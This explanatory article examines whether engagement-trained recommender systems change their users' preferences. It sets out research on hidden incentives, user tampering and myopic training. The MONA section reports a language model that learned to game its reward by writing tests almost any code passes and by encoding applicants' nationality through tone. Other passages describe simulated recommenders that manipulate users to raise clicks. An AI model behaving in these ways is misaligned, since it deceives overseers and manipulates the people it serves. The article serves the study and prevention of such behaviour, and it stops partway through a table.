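# Recommender systems that change their users' preferences: the evidence for sociotechnical and instrumental-convergence accounts

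## How recommenders learn from engagement, and two accounts of the harm

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees, usually by predicting how the user will respond. Recommenders fill the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and pick songs on Spotify and products on Amazon. Most learn from engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, likes, watch time and return visits. Since at least 2019, researchers have argued over a side effect of this training. What people see can change what they like, and a system scored on clicks may score higher once its users' preferences have changed. Some researchers regard this as an early case of a machine-learning system reaching a simple goal by harmful means. Others attribute the harm to the companies that run the feeds, their advertising revenue and weak outside checks.

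### From candidate items to a ranked feed

Platforms keep many details of their recommenders secret, but *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) outlines the process using company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. Automated filters first remove items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough model then narrows the remaining items, which may number in the millions, to about 500 candidates. A slower model scores each candidate for the user at that moment, and the system sorts them by score. Finally, the system adjusts the order, for example to stop one account from filling the top of the feed. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) describes the selected items as those "most advantageous to a platform's goals", which may differ from the user's.

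The score is mostly a weighted sum of the probabilities that the user will like, comment on or share an item. Machine-learning models estimate the probabilities, and the platform sets the weights. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical study of feeds and authenticity, reproduces a simplified formula in which a like counts 1, a comment 3 and a share 10. Time spent on the item adds to the total, and probable clickbait, low-quality news and fake accounts subtract from it.

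If a friend's holiday photo has a 20% chance of a like, 3% of a comment and 0.1% of a share, those three terms give it a score of 0.20 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.30. An angry political post with chances of 5%, 5% and 2% scores 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.40 and ranks higher, although the user is four times as likely to like the photo. If the weight on shares were cut from 10 to 1.5, the photo would rank higher, with 0.29 to the post's 0.23.

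Facebook made a cut of this kind. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes it using documents leaked by the former employee Frances Haugen. In 2018 the company counted a reshare 30 times as heavily as a like. It then found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it lowered the reshare weight to 1.5. The weight on comments stayed high, which Narayanan thinks probably favoured divisive posts, because they draw comments.

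The basic design has stayed the same through several generations of models. According to the description X (2026) published with its code in May, a transformer (the kind of neural network behind chatbots) estimates the probability that a user will take each of 15 actions, from liking and replying to blocking and reporting. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, negative for hostile actions, and adds the results to get a post's score. X has removed all hand-made features, so the model infers relevance from the user's engagement history.

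Narayanan calculates that someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years leaves data on more than half a million videos. Most systems predict a user's response from how similar users engaged with similar posts. These predictions are still poor for any one person. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts they are shown, and on TikTok with a little over 5%.

The responses then go back into training. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes how this works in a system at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. One queue records what users do. A program pairs each action with the data the model held about the user and the item. A training machine adjusts the model on those pairs and, every few minutes, sends the changed parameters to the machines that serve the feed. Liu and colleagues wanted fast updates because users' interests change quickly, a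 problem engineers call concept drift. They treat the drift as a fact about users that the model must keep up with. A feed that changed its users' interests would also produce drift, and the click data would not show that the feed had caused it.

Myopic training credits an item only for the user's immediate response to it, even if engineers retrain the model often. Long-horizon training, usually by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward), also credits the item for what the user does later. According to *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), recommenders were traditionally myopic, but interest in training for long-term engagement has grown. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists Meta, YouTube and Spotify among the companies that have used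 reinforcement learning in live recommenders.

### Two ways to gain clicks

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a recommender whose score depends on predicting clicks can raise that score either by making better predictions or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict.

Suppose a user wants football on 60 of every 100 visits and cooking on the other 40, and clicks only when the single item on offer matches what she wants that day. A system that always offers football gets 60 clicks. If the system learns that she tends to want cooking in the evening, and so matches what she wants on 90 visits, it gets 90 clicks without changing her tastes. Alternatively, it could keep offering football every time until the repeated exposure leads her to want football on 90 visits in 100, which also produces 90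 clicks. A manager who looked only at the click rate could not tell whether the system had predicted her tastes better or changed them.

If the diet works on her, she has undergone a preference shift, a change over time in what a user would choose or value, whatever caused it. Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences at time *t* as a vector *u*, a list of numbers, and each item as another vector *x* of the same length. The value of the item to the user is the dot product *u · x*, found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. In the football case, *u* moves from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.1), so the value of a football item, *x* = (1, 0), rises from 0.6 to 0.9. Engagement metrics reflect this rise but include no penalty for the shift itself. Carroll and colleagues note that a system could overwrite a user's preferences completely and still appear to perform well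 as long as the user stayed engaged.

Krueger and colleagues use a broader term, auto-induced distributional shift (ADS), for any change in the data a learning system receives that its own outputs caused. ADS includes changes in users' preferences caused by a feed, but also changes in who the users are. For example, an outlet that publishes inflammatory material may drive moderate readers away, leaving an audience that is easier to predict even though no single reader has changed. Krueger and colleagues stress that ADS can be desirable. A working collision alarm, for instance, changes the data on collisions because drivers brake when they hear it.

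Preference shifts can also be welcome or ordinary, and people's tastes would change even without recommenders. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, therefore distinguish between preference change, permissible preference change and manipulation. It is hard to decide which changes are permissible because a user may judge the same feed differently once her preferences have changed. In the example, endless football is worth 0.6 by the user's original tastes and 0.9 by her later ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) includes this difference in its formal model of an AI's decisions and compares eight candidate definitions of alignment. Each definition either can permit undesirable influence or requires too much caution to be practical.

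### Changing users, gaining from it, and doing it for the gain

Writers on recommenders often conflate three claims: that the system changes its users, that the change raises the system's score, and, most ambitiously, that the system selects items *because* the resulting change raises its score.

In the football example, a myopic system offers football because 60 is more than 40. Its choices change the user's tastes, and it gains because she clicks more. But it would have made the same choices if her tastes had been fixed, so the gain does not explain its behaviour.

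The explanation changes if football leaves her tastes unchanged but cooking is habit-forming, so that after 100 visits of nothing but cooking she clicks on it 95 times in 100. Those first 100 visits bring in 40 clicks, 20 fewer than football would have, but every later 100 bring in 95 instead of 60. Myopic training favours football because it ignores these later gains. Training that counts clicks over the next 1,000 visits favours cooking, by 895 clicks to 600, and only because of cooking's effect on her tastes.

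Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the ambitious claim in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that algorithms that maximise clicks do more than show people what they already like: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." He added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click, so the algorithm learns to modify the user's mind to increase its reward. He listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. The trade publication Computing reported in *Social media* that he repeated the argument in his BBC Reith Lectures.

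Zach Freitas-Groff looked for evidence in a 2021 blog post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell described, but doubted that existing ones did. He argued that making people more predictable is hard, and that any gain from it would be swamped by noise and by the much larger gain from serving the tastes people already have. He also distinguished changing people's preferences from giving them information, since a system that introduces someone to a new channel may earn many later clicks without changing what that person wants.

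In a forum discussion that included no measurements of users, one commenter pointed out that Facebook had experimented with reinforcement learning for its notifications, which could reward a system for shaping users' later behaviour. As a test, another commenter asked whether training would still select a model that shows extreme content if that content did *not* make people more predictable. The commenter guessed that it would, because extreme content also gets immediate clicks. If so, Russell's explanation would be wrong even if feeds do radicalise people.

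Russell's passage has two further weak points. First, a predictable user isn't necessarily profitable, since one who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but generates no revenue. Carroll and colleagues describe the incentive more carefully, as one to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Second, his argument requires a learner that gets credit for later clicks, whereas Thorburn and colleagues describe the models inside an ordinary ranker as trained on past engagement to make accurate predictions. Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

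### Why behaviour is a poor guide to what users want

A feed can also harm people without changing them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan begin *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* with a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips without thinking. The host infers that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away.

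Their model splits the user into two decision-makers. System 2 is reflective, and its wishes count as the user's real ones. System 1 is impulsive. After each item, system 2 wants to go on with probability *q*. Each item also tempts system 1 with probability *p*, and when it does, the user continues whether or not system 2 has had enough. Let *v* be the average value of an item while system 2 is interested, and *W* the value of spending the same time elsewhere. The expected length of a session, in items, is

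1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

and its expected value to the user is

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

In each formula, the left-hand term covers the part of the session the user wants, and the right-hand term covers the part she continues without wanting to. If the formula's value is below zero, she stops visiting.

With *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, a user who faces no temptation (*p* = 0) views five items and gains 5. At *p* = 0.5 she views six and gains 4, and at *p* = 0.8 she views nine and gains 1. At *p* = 0.9 the value would be −4, so she deletes the app. A company that tracked session length would have recorded steady growth until she left. Long sessions can also be good for her. If the content holds system 2's interest for longer (*q* = 0.875, with *p* = 0.5), she also views nine items, but gains 7.

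The platform in this model is altruistic and has no advertisers. It goes wrong only because it assumes that users' behaviour shows what they prefer. This can happen even though users' preferences stay fixed and the feed has no long-term strategy. The model is therefore a problem for accounts that blame the profit motive alone, and equally for accounts that blame a learner's strategy.

Platforms rely heavily on behavioural data because it is plentiful. Narayanan quotes YouTube researchers who in 2016 trained on completed watches rather than thumbs-up ratings and surveys, because there were orders of magnitude more completed watches. The two kinds of signal differ in data as well as in theory. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based ranking selected for them.

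Users could in principle correct the feed by refusing tempting items. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, analyses when this is worthwhile. Users who refuse give up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, so only those who look far enough ahead will do it, and the required horizon can be long. The rest end up serving the algorithm's objective. Adding a small deliberate signal to the interface, such as an extra click to register disinterest, shortens the required horizon considerably but leaves the learner's goal of maximising engagement in place.

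### The convergence account and the sociotechnical account

The convergence account, whose best-known proponent is Russell, attributes the harm to optimisation itself. Influencing people is useful for many ends, so training that rewards a system for people's later behaviour will tend to produce influence over them, even if no one intends it and regardless of what exactly is rewarded or who owns the system. Krueger and colleagues put this in machine-learning terms. Designers specify the end, such as accurate prediction, but not the means, so a system can raise its score by altering its users, which amounts to a form of cheating. Carroll and colleagues add reasons why some preferences would be worth inducing. A platform may have more content for certain tastes, and strong tastes may generate more engagement than mild ones. On this account, recommenders are a modest instance of instrumental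 convergence, the thesis that the same intermediate steps are useful for very different goals, and more capable learners would make the problem worse.

The sociotechnical account attributes the harm to the whole arrangement of software, users, creators, owners and rules. Narayanan argues that "rabbit holes" emerge from YouTube's algorithm and its users' habits together, so it is a mistake to ask which of the two produces them. Creators adapt to the ranking. A former social media producer at Fox News described posting divisive material on purpose to draw comments. Owners decide what to tolerate. In early 2021 Facebook trained a model to demote posts that surveyed users considered "bad for the world", found that people then opened the app less often, and deployed a weaker version. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute ties such decisions to revenue, because session length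 and return visits measure the attention that companies sell to advertisers. The taxonomy *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) observes that damage to society need not come from any single incident or from a system behaving badly.

One can accept much of both accounts. Chan and colleagues argue that goal-directed systems with long planning horizons have incentives to manipulate users. They also argue that economic pressure and company culture explain why such systems exist. Critics object that describing software as an agent hides the people responsible for it. Chan and colleagues reply that humans can remain responsible, much as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm.

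The two accounts nonetheless lead to different expectations. The expectations below are inferences from each account, because its proponents have seldom stated them as predictions.

| | Convergence account | Sociotechnical account |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon length | Harm grows as training credits later responses and shrinks under myopic training | Myopic feeds already do much of the harm, and a change of horizon alone alters little |
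| Learner capability | Stronger learners find more effective ways to influence users | A simple ranker with badly chosen weights can do as much damage as a strong one |
| Business model | A non-commercial service with the same training target shows similar harm | Harm falls when revenue no longer depends on attention, even if the learning method stays the same |
| Oversight | Rules and audits help only if they change what training rewards or which actions the system can take | Audits, user controls and legal duties help by changing what owners and users do |

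Some findings would be consistent with both accounts. Proponents of the convergence account, including Carroll and colleagues explicitly, accept that myopic systems also change their users, so a myopic feed that shifts preferences doesn't refute their view. Distinguishing the accounts requires a comparison that keeps the company, users and content the same and lengthens only the horizon. Companies rarely provide one, because they adopt long-horizon training for commercial reasons and tend to change other things at the same time. If harm rose after such a switch, proponents of the convergence account could attribute it to the new learner, while proponents of the sociotechnical account could attribute it to the decision to install it.

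Published code only partly explains how a recommender works. When Twitter released its ranking code in 2023, it withheld the trained models and the data for privacy reasons. Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, concluded that understanding the loop between users and the algorithm would take extensive research and experiments. The newer code from X may reveal even less. Gregor Wiedemann, in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, noted that readers of earlier versions could directly see a preference for Elon Musk's posts and measurements that favoured Republican posts over Democratic ones. A learned model now controls the selection, so such preferences are harder to see in the code.

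## Tests of whether a short-sighted learner stays short-sighted

Myopic training ignores later clicks, so it seems to guard against strategies such as building up a user's taste for cooking. Krueger and colleagues tested this in 2020 on simulated tasks with very small learners. Ordinary myopic learners almost always stayed short-sighted. But when the experimenters added a routine that periodically replaced the worst performers with copies of the best, many learners began to give up immediate reward for later reward, even though the reward stayed the same. *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, presented an earlier version of the idea at a 2019 workshop on safe machine learning.

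### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* when the behaviour would raise the learner's measured performance. The incentive is *revealed* to the learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually performs the behaviour.

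A news recommender that is scored on accuracy gets a higher score if its less predictable readers leave, so it has an incentive to drive them away. Myopic training can hide this incentive because it never connects a recommendation with the later make-up of the audience. Training that does make the connection reveals the incentive, but the recommender still may not act on it, perhaps because it is too hard to predict which articles drive people away, or because other ways of raising accuracy work better.

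Engineers routinely hide incentives from the models they train. For example, they keep test data out of training because a model would score better on its final test if it memorised the answers. But good behaviour alone doesn't prove that an incentive is hidden. A recommender might leave its users' preferences unchanged only because it isn't capable enough to change them, and a larger model could then behave differently. Krueger and colleagues therefore built what they call unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on single pieces of code. The tasks are so simple that a learner can be expected to pursue any incentive its training reveals.

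A recommender may still change its users' tastes as a side effect when the incentive to do so is hidden from it. The forum post *Counterfactual control incentives* gives an extreme case in which every available post would alter a reader's opinion, so the opinion changes whichever post the system chooses. To forbid the change, engineers would have to train the system to keep preferences as they are. Krueger and colleagues often prefer to hide the incentive, because they do not want a system that works to stop people from changing their minds after hearing good arguments.

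Hiding protects users only if side effects tend to be milder than changes that raise the score. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* questions that assumption. Its broader definition of an influence incentive covers any objective whose successful pursuit changes preferences, even if the change doesn't raise the score.

### A prediction task with a shortcut

The unit test for supervised learning has no users and no inputs. On each step the learner predicts two numbers, *y*₁ and *y*₂, drawn from normal distributions:

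*y*₁ ~ N(0, *s*σ²) and *y*₂ ~ N(0, 1).

*y*₁ and *y*₂ both have a mean of 0. The variance of *y*₁ depends on a state *s*, which is either 0 or 1. If the learner predicts a value above 0.5 for *y*₂, then *s* = 0 on the next step and *y*₁ is exactly 0. Otherwise *s* = 1 and *y*₁ is noisy.

Training penalises squared error, so on any one step the best prediction for both numbers is 0. A learner that always predicts 0 for both has an expected error of σ² on *y*₁ and 1 on *y*₂. If it predicts just over 0.5 for *y*₂ instead, its expected error there rises to 1 + 0.5² = 1.25, but from the next step on it makes no error on *y*₁. With σ² = 1, the total falls from 2 to 1.25 per step. The shortcut lowers the total error whenever σ² is above 0.25. It corresponds to a recommender that predicts clicks a little worse today in a way that makes its users easier to predict tomorrow.

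Ordinary training adjusts the predictions to reduce the current step's error. A high prediction for *y*₂ increases that error, and its benefit comes one step later, when training no longer links that benefit to the prediction. Learners trained this way passed the test, with predictions for *y*₂ near 0.

### A prisoner's dilemma against the learner's own past

For reinforcement learning, Krueger and colleagues adapted the prisoner's dilemma. In the standard game, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. Here the learner's opponent is its own previous move. The rewards are:

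| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected on the last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated on the last step | 1/2 | 0 |

In either row, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating. But cooperating moves the learner to the lower row for the next step, where either action earns 1 more than in the upper row. Constant defection earns −1/2 a step and constant cooperation earns 0. A learner that cooperates at random with probability *p* averages (*p* − 1)/2 a step, so its long-run reward rises with *p*.

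Cooperation counts as failure in this test because the experimenters set the discount factor, the weight that training gives to later rewards, to 0. A learner that cooperates is giving up immediate reward for later reward, when its training should have made it short-sighted.

Each learner has a single adjustable number, which determines its probability of defecting. REINFORCE, a standard algorithm, changes that number to make actions followed by higher rewards more likely. With a discount factor of 0, REINFORCE counts only the reward on the same step, and learners trained by it alone learned to defect.

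### Why selection restores foresight

Population-based training runs many learners in parallel. Every *T* steps, it ranks them by performance and replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It then makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Engineers use the method to find good settings during training, but it also copies the learners' parameters, so it can select for particular behaviour. This selection forms an outer loop around the ordinary training, which is the inner loop. Researchers call such arrangements meta-learning.

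In both unit tests, the program ranked learners only by their performance on the last step of the interval, but that performance still depends on earlier choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner earns 0 or 1/2 if it cooperated on the previous step, and −1/2 or −1 if it defected. The ranking therefore favours learners that cooperated earlier, and copying spreads their parameters. REINFORCE still pushes each learner towards defection, but selection can outweigh that push.

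Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five cooperating learners that a program ranks after every step. If one switches to defection, it earns 1/2 while the others earn 0, so the program replaces one of the cooperators with a copy of it. On the next step the copy also earns 1/2, because the learner it replaced had just cooperated, but the original defector earns −1/2. One step later both defectors earn −1/2 while the three cooperators still earn 0, so the program begins replacing defectors with cooperators.

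The experiments used populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. Failures were most common with large populations and short intervals between rounds of selection. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for the program to copy, and short intervals allow more rounds for the same amount of ordinary training. Population-based training also caused failures in the supervised test.

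A longer time horizon cannot be the whole explanation, because learners failed even with an interval of one step. Krueger and colleagues think selection also acted on a correlation between cooperation and reward. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the last step too, so cooperators tend to have higher rewards at any given moment, even though cooperating lowers the current reward.

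Two control experiments aimed to separate these explanations. One replaced population-based training with an outer REINFORCE loop that maximised the total reward over the interval. Learners then failed only when the interval was longer than one step, as the time-horizon explanation predicts. Foresight can evidently return through other outer loops that take later reward into account. A company that repeatedly keeps whichever version of its feed tests best may be running such a loop manually.

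### Foresight without an outer loop

The other control used Q-learning with no outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each action, in this case as the average immediate reward that had followed it so far. The learner chose at random 10% of the time and otherwise took the action with the higher estimate. Although the discount factor was again 0, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

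If the learner had cooperated on half of all previous steps regardless of what it did next, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −1/2, so it would learn to defect. In practice it tends to repeat its last action, so cooperation usually follows cooperation and earns 0. An occasional random defection then earns 1/2, which raises the estimate for defecting. Once that estimate exceeds the one for cooperating, the learner switches to defection and starts earning −1/2 a step. This lowers the estimate for defecting, and the learner returns to cooperating. In the runs that kept cooperating, both estimates stayed around −0.07.

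This failure was harder to produce than the main result suggests. In the full set of 30 runs, which includes the first five, 10 learners mostly cooperated. Krueger and colleagues had given each learner an invented memory of defecting twice in a row for a reward of −1/2, and had set the game as though the learner had just cooperated. Without this start, every learner defected. The cooperation continued, however, when they extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, although they have no proof that it would last indefinitely.

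Theory helps explain why the estimates never settled. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Bell and colleagues showed in 2021 that algorithms like Q-learning may never reach the best policy when rewards depend on the learner's own policy. They cannot converge to a policy if a learner following it would do better by taking another action. At a discount factor of 0, steady cooperation is such a policy, because a steady cooperator always gains 1/2 by defecting.

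REINFORCE and Q-learning had the same reward and the same discount factor, but only Q-learning sometimes cooperated without an outer loop. Engineers therefore cannot guarantee that a learner will be short-sighted just by setting its discount factor to 0.

### A simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues also built a simple news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. On each step one user arrives, the recommender places a type of article at the top, and the user clicks on something. Let *W* be the user type's interest in the top article and *g* its loyalty, which determines how often users of that type visit. After each step,

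*g* increases by 0.03 × *W*, and *W* increases by 0.003.

The program then rescales the user type's interests to keep their overall size constant, so greater interest in one topic means less in others. The loyalty rule represents people's tendency to return to outlets that suit them. The interest rule draws on psychological experiments in which people found false stories more believable if they had seen them before.

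The recommender was a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units that learned only to predict the current click. In each of 20 trials, 20 learners each started with their own copy of the same audience. The experimenters ran every trial with and without population-based training, which selected learners for accuracy every 10 steps.

With selection, accuracy rose faster, users' interests shifted sooner and further, and the mix of user types changed more quickly. The mix typically narrowed to a single type within a few hundred steps.

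Selection might have increased these shifts only by making the recommenders more accurate, so Krueger and colleagues compared shifts at each level of accuracy. Learners under selection caused less shift than the others below 60% accuracy and more above it, which suggests that only relatively strong learners could exploit the incentive. This fits the convergence account's claim that harm grows with capability, but even the strong learners were tiny networks in a simulated world with ten kinds of people.

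Krueger and colleagues wrote the rules by which the simulated users change, so the experiment is not evidence that real feeds change anyone. Even the recommenders without selection shifted their users. The useful result is the difference between recommenders with and without selection, because both had the same users, articles and training target. That difference appeared only in simulations where the audience began as a roughly even mix and its composition could change faster than individual interests. The researchers suspect that when interests change too quickly, learners have to keep relearning the task and selection has little to build on.

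### Moving learners between environments

The proposed remedy, context swapping, trains *N* learners in *N* copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy after every step. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates still loses 1/2, but the later benefit of 1 goes to the next learner to arrive in that copy. Population-based training ranks learners against one another, so cooperation now helps a competitor. If *N* is larger than the number of steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to the same copy before the next round.

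In the unit tests, context swapping reduced failures nearly to the level of ordinary training, and no Q-learner went on to cooperate most of the time. The main exception was with 10 learners and an interval of one step, where up to 20% of actions were still cooperative.

Swapping did not work in the news feed. Under selection, users changed about as fast and as much with swapping as without it, and when there was no selection, swapping mostly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues had expected problems because the audiences in different copies grow apart, so a good recommendation for one may be bad for another. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) similarly compares the method to drawing on a fixed pool of diverging worlds. The method also assumes the copies don't affect one another, which would be hard to arrange on a social network where users in different groups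 talk to each other.

### Long-term measures in short-sighted training

Myopic training can also take later results into account if the score includes them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* discusses the system YouTube described in 2016, which ranked videos by expected watch time. If such a system picked each video by predicted watch time for the whole session, it would choose one video at a time without planning. But the prediction would include what the user watches afterwards, which depends on the system's later recommendations.

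Engineers then retrain the predictor on data from the updated feed. Each retrained predictor estimates how well the current feed does in the long run, and choosing the items with the highest estimates improves on that feed. Repeating these two steps amounts to policy iteration, a standard method in reinforcement learning. If the estimates are accurate enough, the system ends up with the same policy as a learner trained for the long term from the start.

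The cooking habit shows how this could happen. Suppose a system predicts clicks over the next 1,000 visits, and some users have already watched enough cooking to form the habit. The first round of data shows that these users click on cooking more than football, so the system offers them cooking. After the next round, the system also predicts more total clicks from showing cooking to users who are one visit short of the habit. Each further round extends this prediction to users who have seen less cooking, until the system offers cooking to newcomers. The process stalls if too few users have watched enough cooking to supply the data.

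The paper acknowledges that long-term effects are hard to estimate, that users and content keep changing, and that real feeds filter and reorder items after scoring them. Nobody has measured how much these obstacles limit the system's influence.

Repeated retraining does not always move a system further from its starting point. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) analyses language models trained partly on text from earlier models, and finds that a relatively small amount of real data keeps training stable. For example, if real text makes up 10% of each training set and the latest model writes the rest, the gap between the model's distribution and the real one shrinks by 10% each round. For the same stability, a recommender would need a comparable supply of clicks from people whose tastes the feed had not influenced.

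### Tests on language models

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trained a much larger learner, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two-step tasks that did not involve recommender users. It compared ordinary reinforcement learning, which credits the first step with the reward from the second, with myopic training on the same rewards.

In a programming task, the model first wrote tests and then wrote code to pass them. Training rewarded correct tests, but not thorough ones. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that almost any code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The myopically trained model had a lower measured reward but wrote better code. It had also tried easy tests during training, so it did not avoid the strategy just because it had never found it.

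Farquhar and colleagues tested myopic training on a loan task. The model rewrote an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the new text. The data were constructed so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, for instance by describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. Myopic training prevented this.

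The researchers then changed the scoring. They gave the rewritten application to a fixed copy of a decision-making model and used the reward from that model's decision as the score. Training was still myopic, but the hidden signals came back because the immediate score now included a later outcome. A recommender scored on predicted session time has the same weakness.

Myopic training also doesn't prevent harmful actions that earn immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear. For recommenders, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of clickbait, and warns that shortening the horizon to prevent habit-forming strategies may make clickbait the best strategy instead.

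Selection can also favour investment in later performance when the learner is a language model. *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) describes coding agents that came to accept early failures when these yielded useful information, although their training never explicitly rewarded exploration. However, the agents invested in knowledge about a programming task and had no users whose preferences they could change.

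The prisoner's dilemma test is harder to apply to a finished language model because it was designed for learning algorithms. In *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, one of the test's creators suggests either describing the game in a prompt or fine-tuning the model on the game with myopic rewards, and considers cooperation after such fine-tuning fairly strong evidence of a dangerous model. The post reports no results.

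One reason to run the test is that short-sighted training might still produce a far-sighted model. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) speculates that a model trained only to predict the next word could learn to reason as though its choice also determined what its future copies choose. It might then make a worse prediction now so that later text is more predictable. A model could also cooperate with its future copies because its training text contains many descriptions of people who plan ahead. A commenter on the post doubted that researchers could tell a far-sighted model from one imitating a far-sighted person. The post's author suggested testing models on material very unlike their training data, such as an invented language.

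## Simulated recommenders that profit from changing their users

Krueger and colleagues studied learners whose training was meant to make them short-sighted. Two later simulations explicitly rewarded recommenders for future clicks, as a company does when it trains for long-term engagement. In both, the recommenders learned to increase engagement by changing their simulated users. Both results depend heavily on the researchers' rules for how users change.

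### Incentives as paths in a diagram

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) show how to check whether a system could gain by influencing a particular variable. They draw a causal influence diagram, a network in which each arrow means that one variable affects another. Some nodes stand for the system's decisions, some for the utility that training rewards, and the rest for everything else. In their recommender example, the decision is which posts to show and the utility is clicks. One arrow runs directly from posts to clicks, because people click on posts that suit them. Another path runs from posts to the user's opinions and then to clicks.

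A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable if a path leads from the decision, through that variable, to the utility. The user's later opinions lie on such a path, but her original opinions do not, because the system cannot change what she thought before it showed her anything. Side effects that don't influence the utility are also excluded. If political posts made her sleep badly but her sleep had no effect on her clicks, the system would have no incentive to affect her sleep.

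The exact definition compares two expected utilities. Let *U* be the clicks that an optimal policy earns. Let *U*(*X_d*) be the clicks it would earn if it showed the same posts but the variable *X* took the value that some other decision *d* would have given it. The system has an instrumental control incentive on *X* if, for every optimal policy and given what the system knows,

E[*U*(*X_d*)] ≠ E[*U*].

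For the user whose taste for cooking is habit-forming, the choice of posts across all 1,000 visits can be treated as one decision. Showing her only cooking posts earns 895 clicks. If she saw the same posts but had the tastes she would have developed from seeing football posts, she would click on 40% of them, or 400 in all. Because these totals differ, the system has an incentive to control her tastes. Myopic training removes the causal path from posts through tastes to clicks, and therefore the incentive, because today's post affects her tastes too late to change today's click.

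Everitt and colleagues note that their method cannot measure how strong an incentive is and requires knowing the causal relationships in advance. An engineer using it would find a causal path through users' opinions in almost any feed trained for long-term clicks, including one that could gain almost nothing by changing its users.

### Hidden opinions and user tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (first circulated in 2021), Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) apply these diagrams to recommenders trained by reinforcement learning. Such a recommender bases its recommendations on a record of the user's recent behaviour, called the state, such as the number of clicks on each topic in the last hour and the last day.

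In their example of what the record leaves out, two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article about federal politics.

Kasirzadeh and Evans add a variable, θ, for the user's opinions, which the system never observes. A recommendation can change θ, θ affects the user's next clicks, and those clicks enter the record that determines the reward. Because of this path, the system can have an instrumental control incentive on those opinions. To act on this incentive, it only has to learn that some sequences of posts lead to more clicks than others, which doesn't require representing opinions.

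They call user tampering *learnable* if the system can influence θ and would raise its expected reward by doing so. A system *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences. The second definition gives a precise test of whether a system selects items because of the changes they cause.

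Neither definition requires harm, so a language-learning app would also count as exploiting user tampering if it recommended dull grammar exercises early on because learners who had done them came to enjoy harder texts.

### A feed that polarises users before it pleases them

In the experiment by Kasirzadeh and Evans, a recommender shows a user 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It earns one point per click. The simulated population has five users, who start with these probabilities of clicking:

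| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

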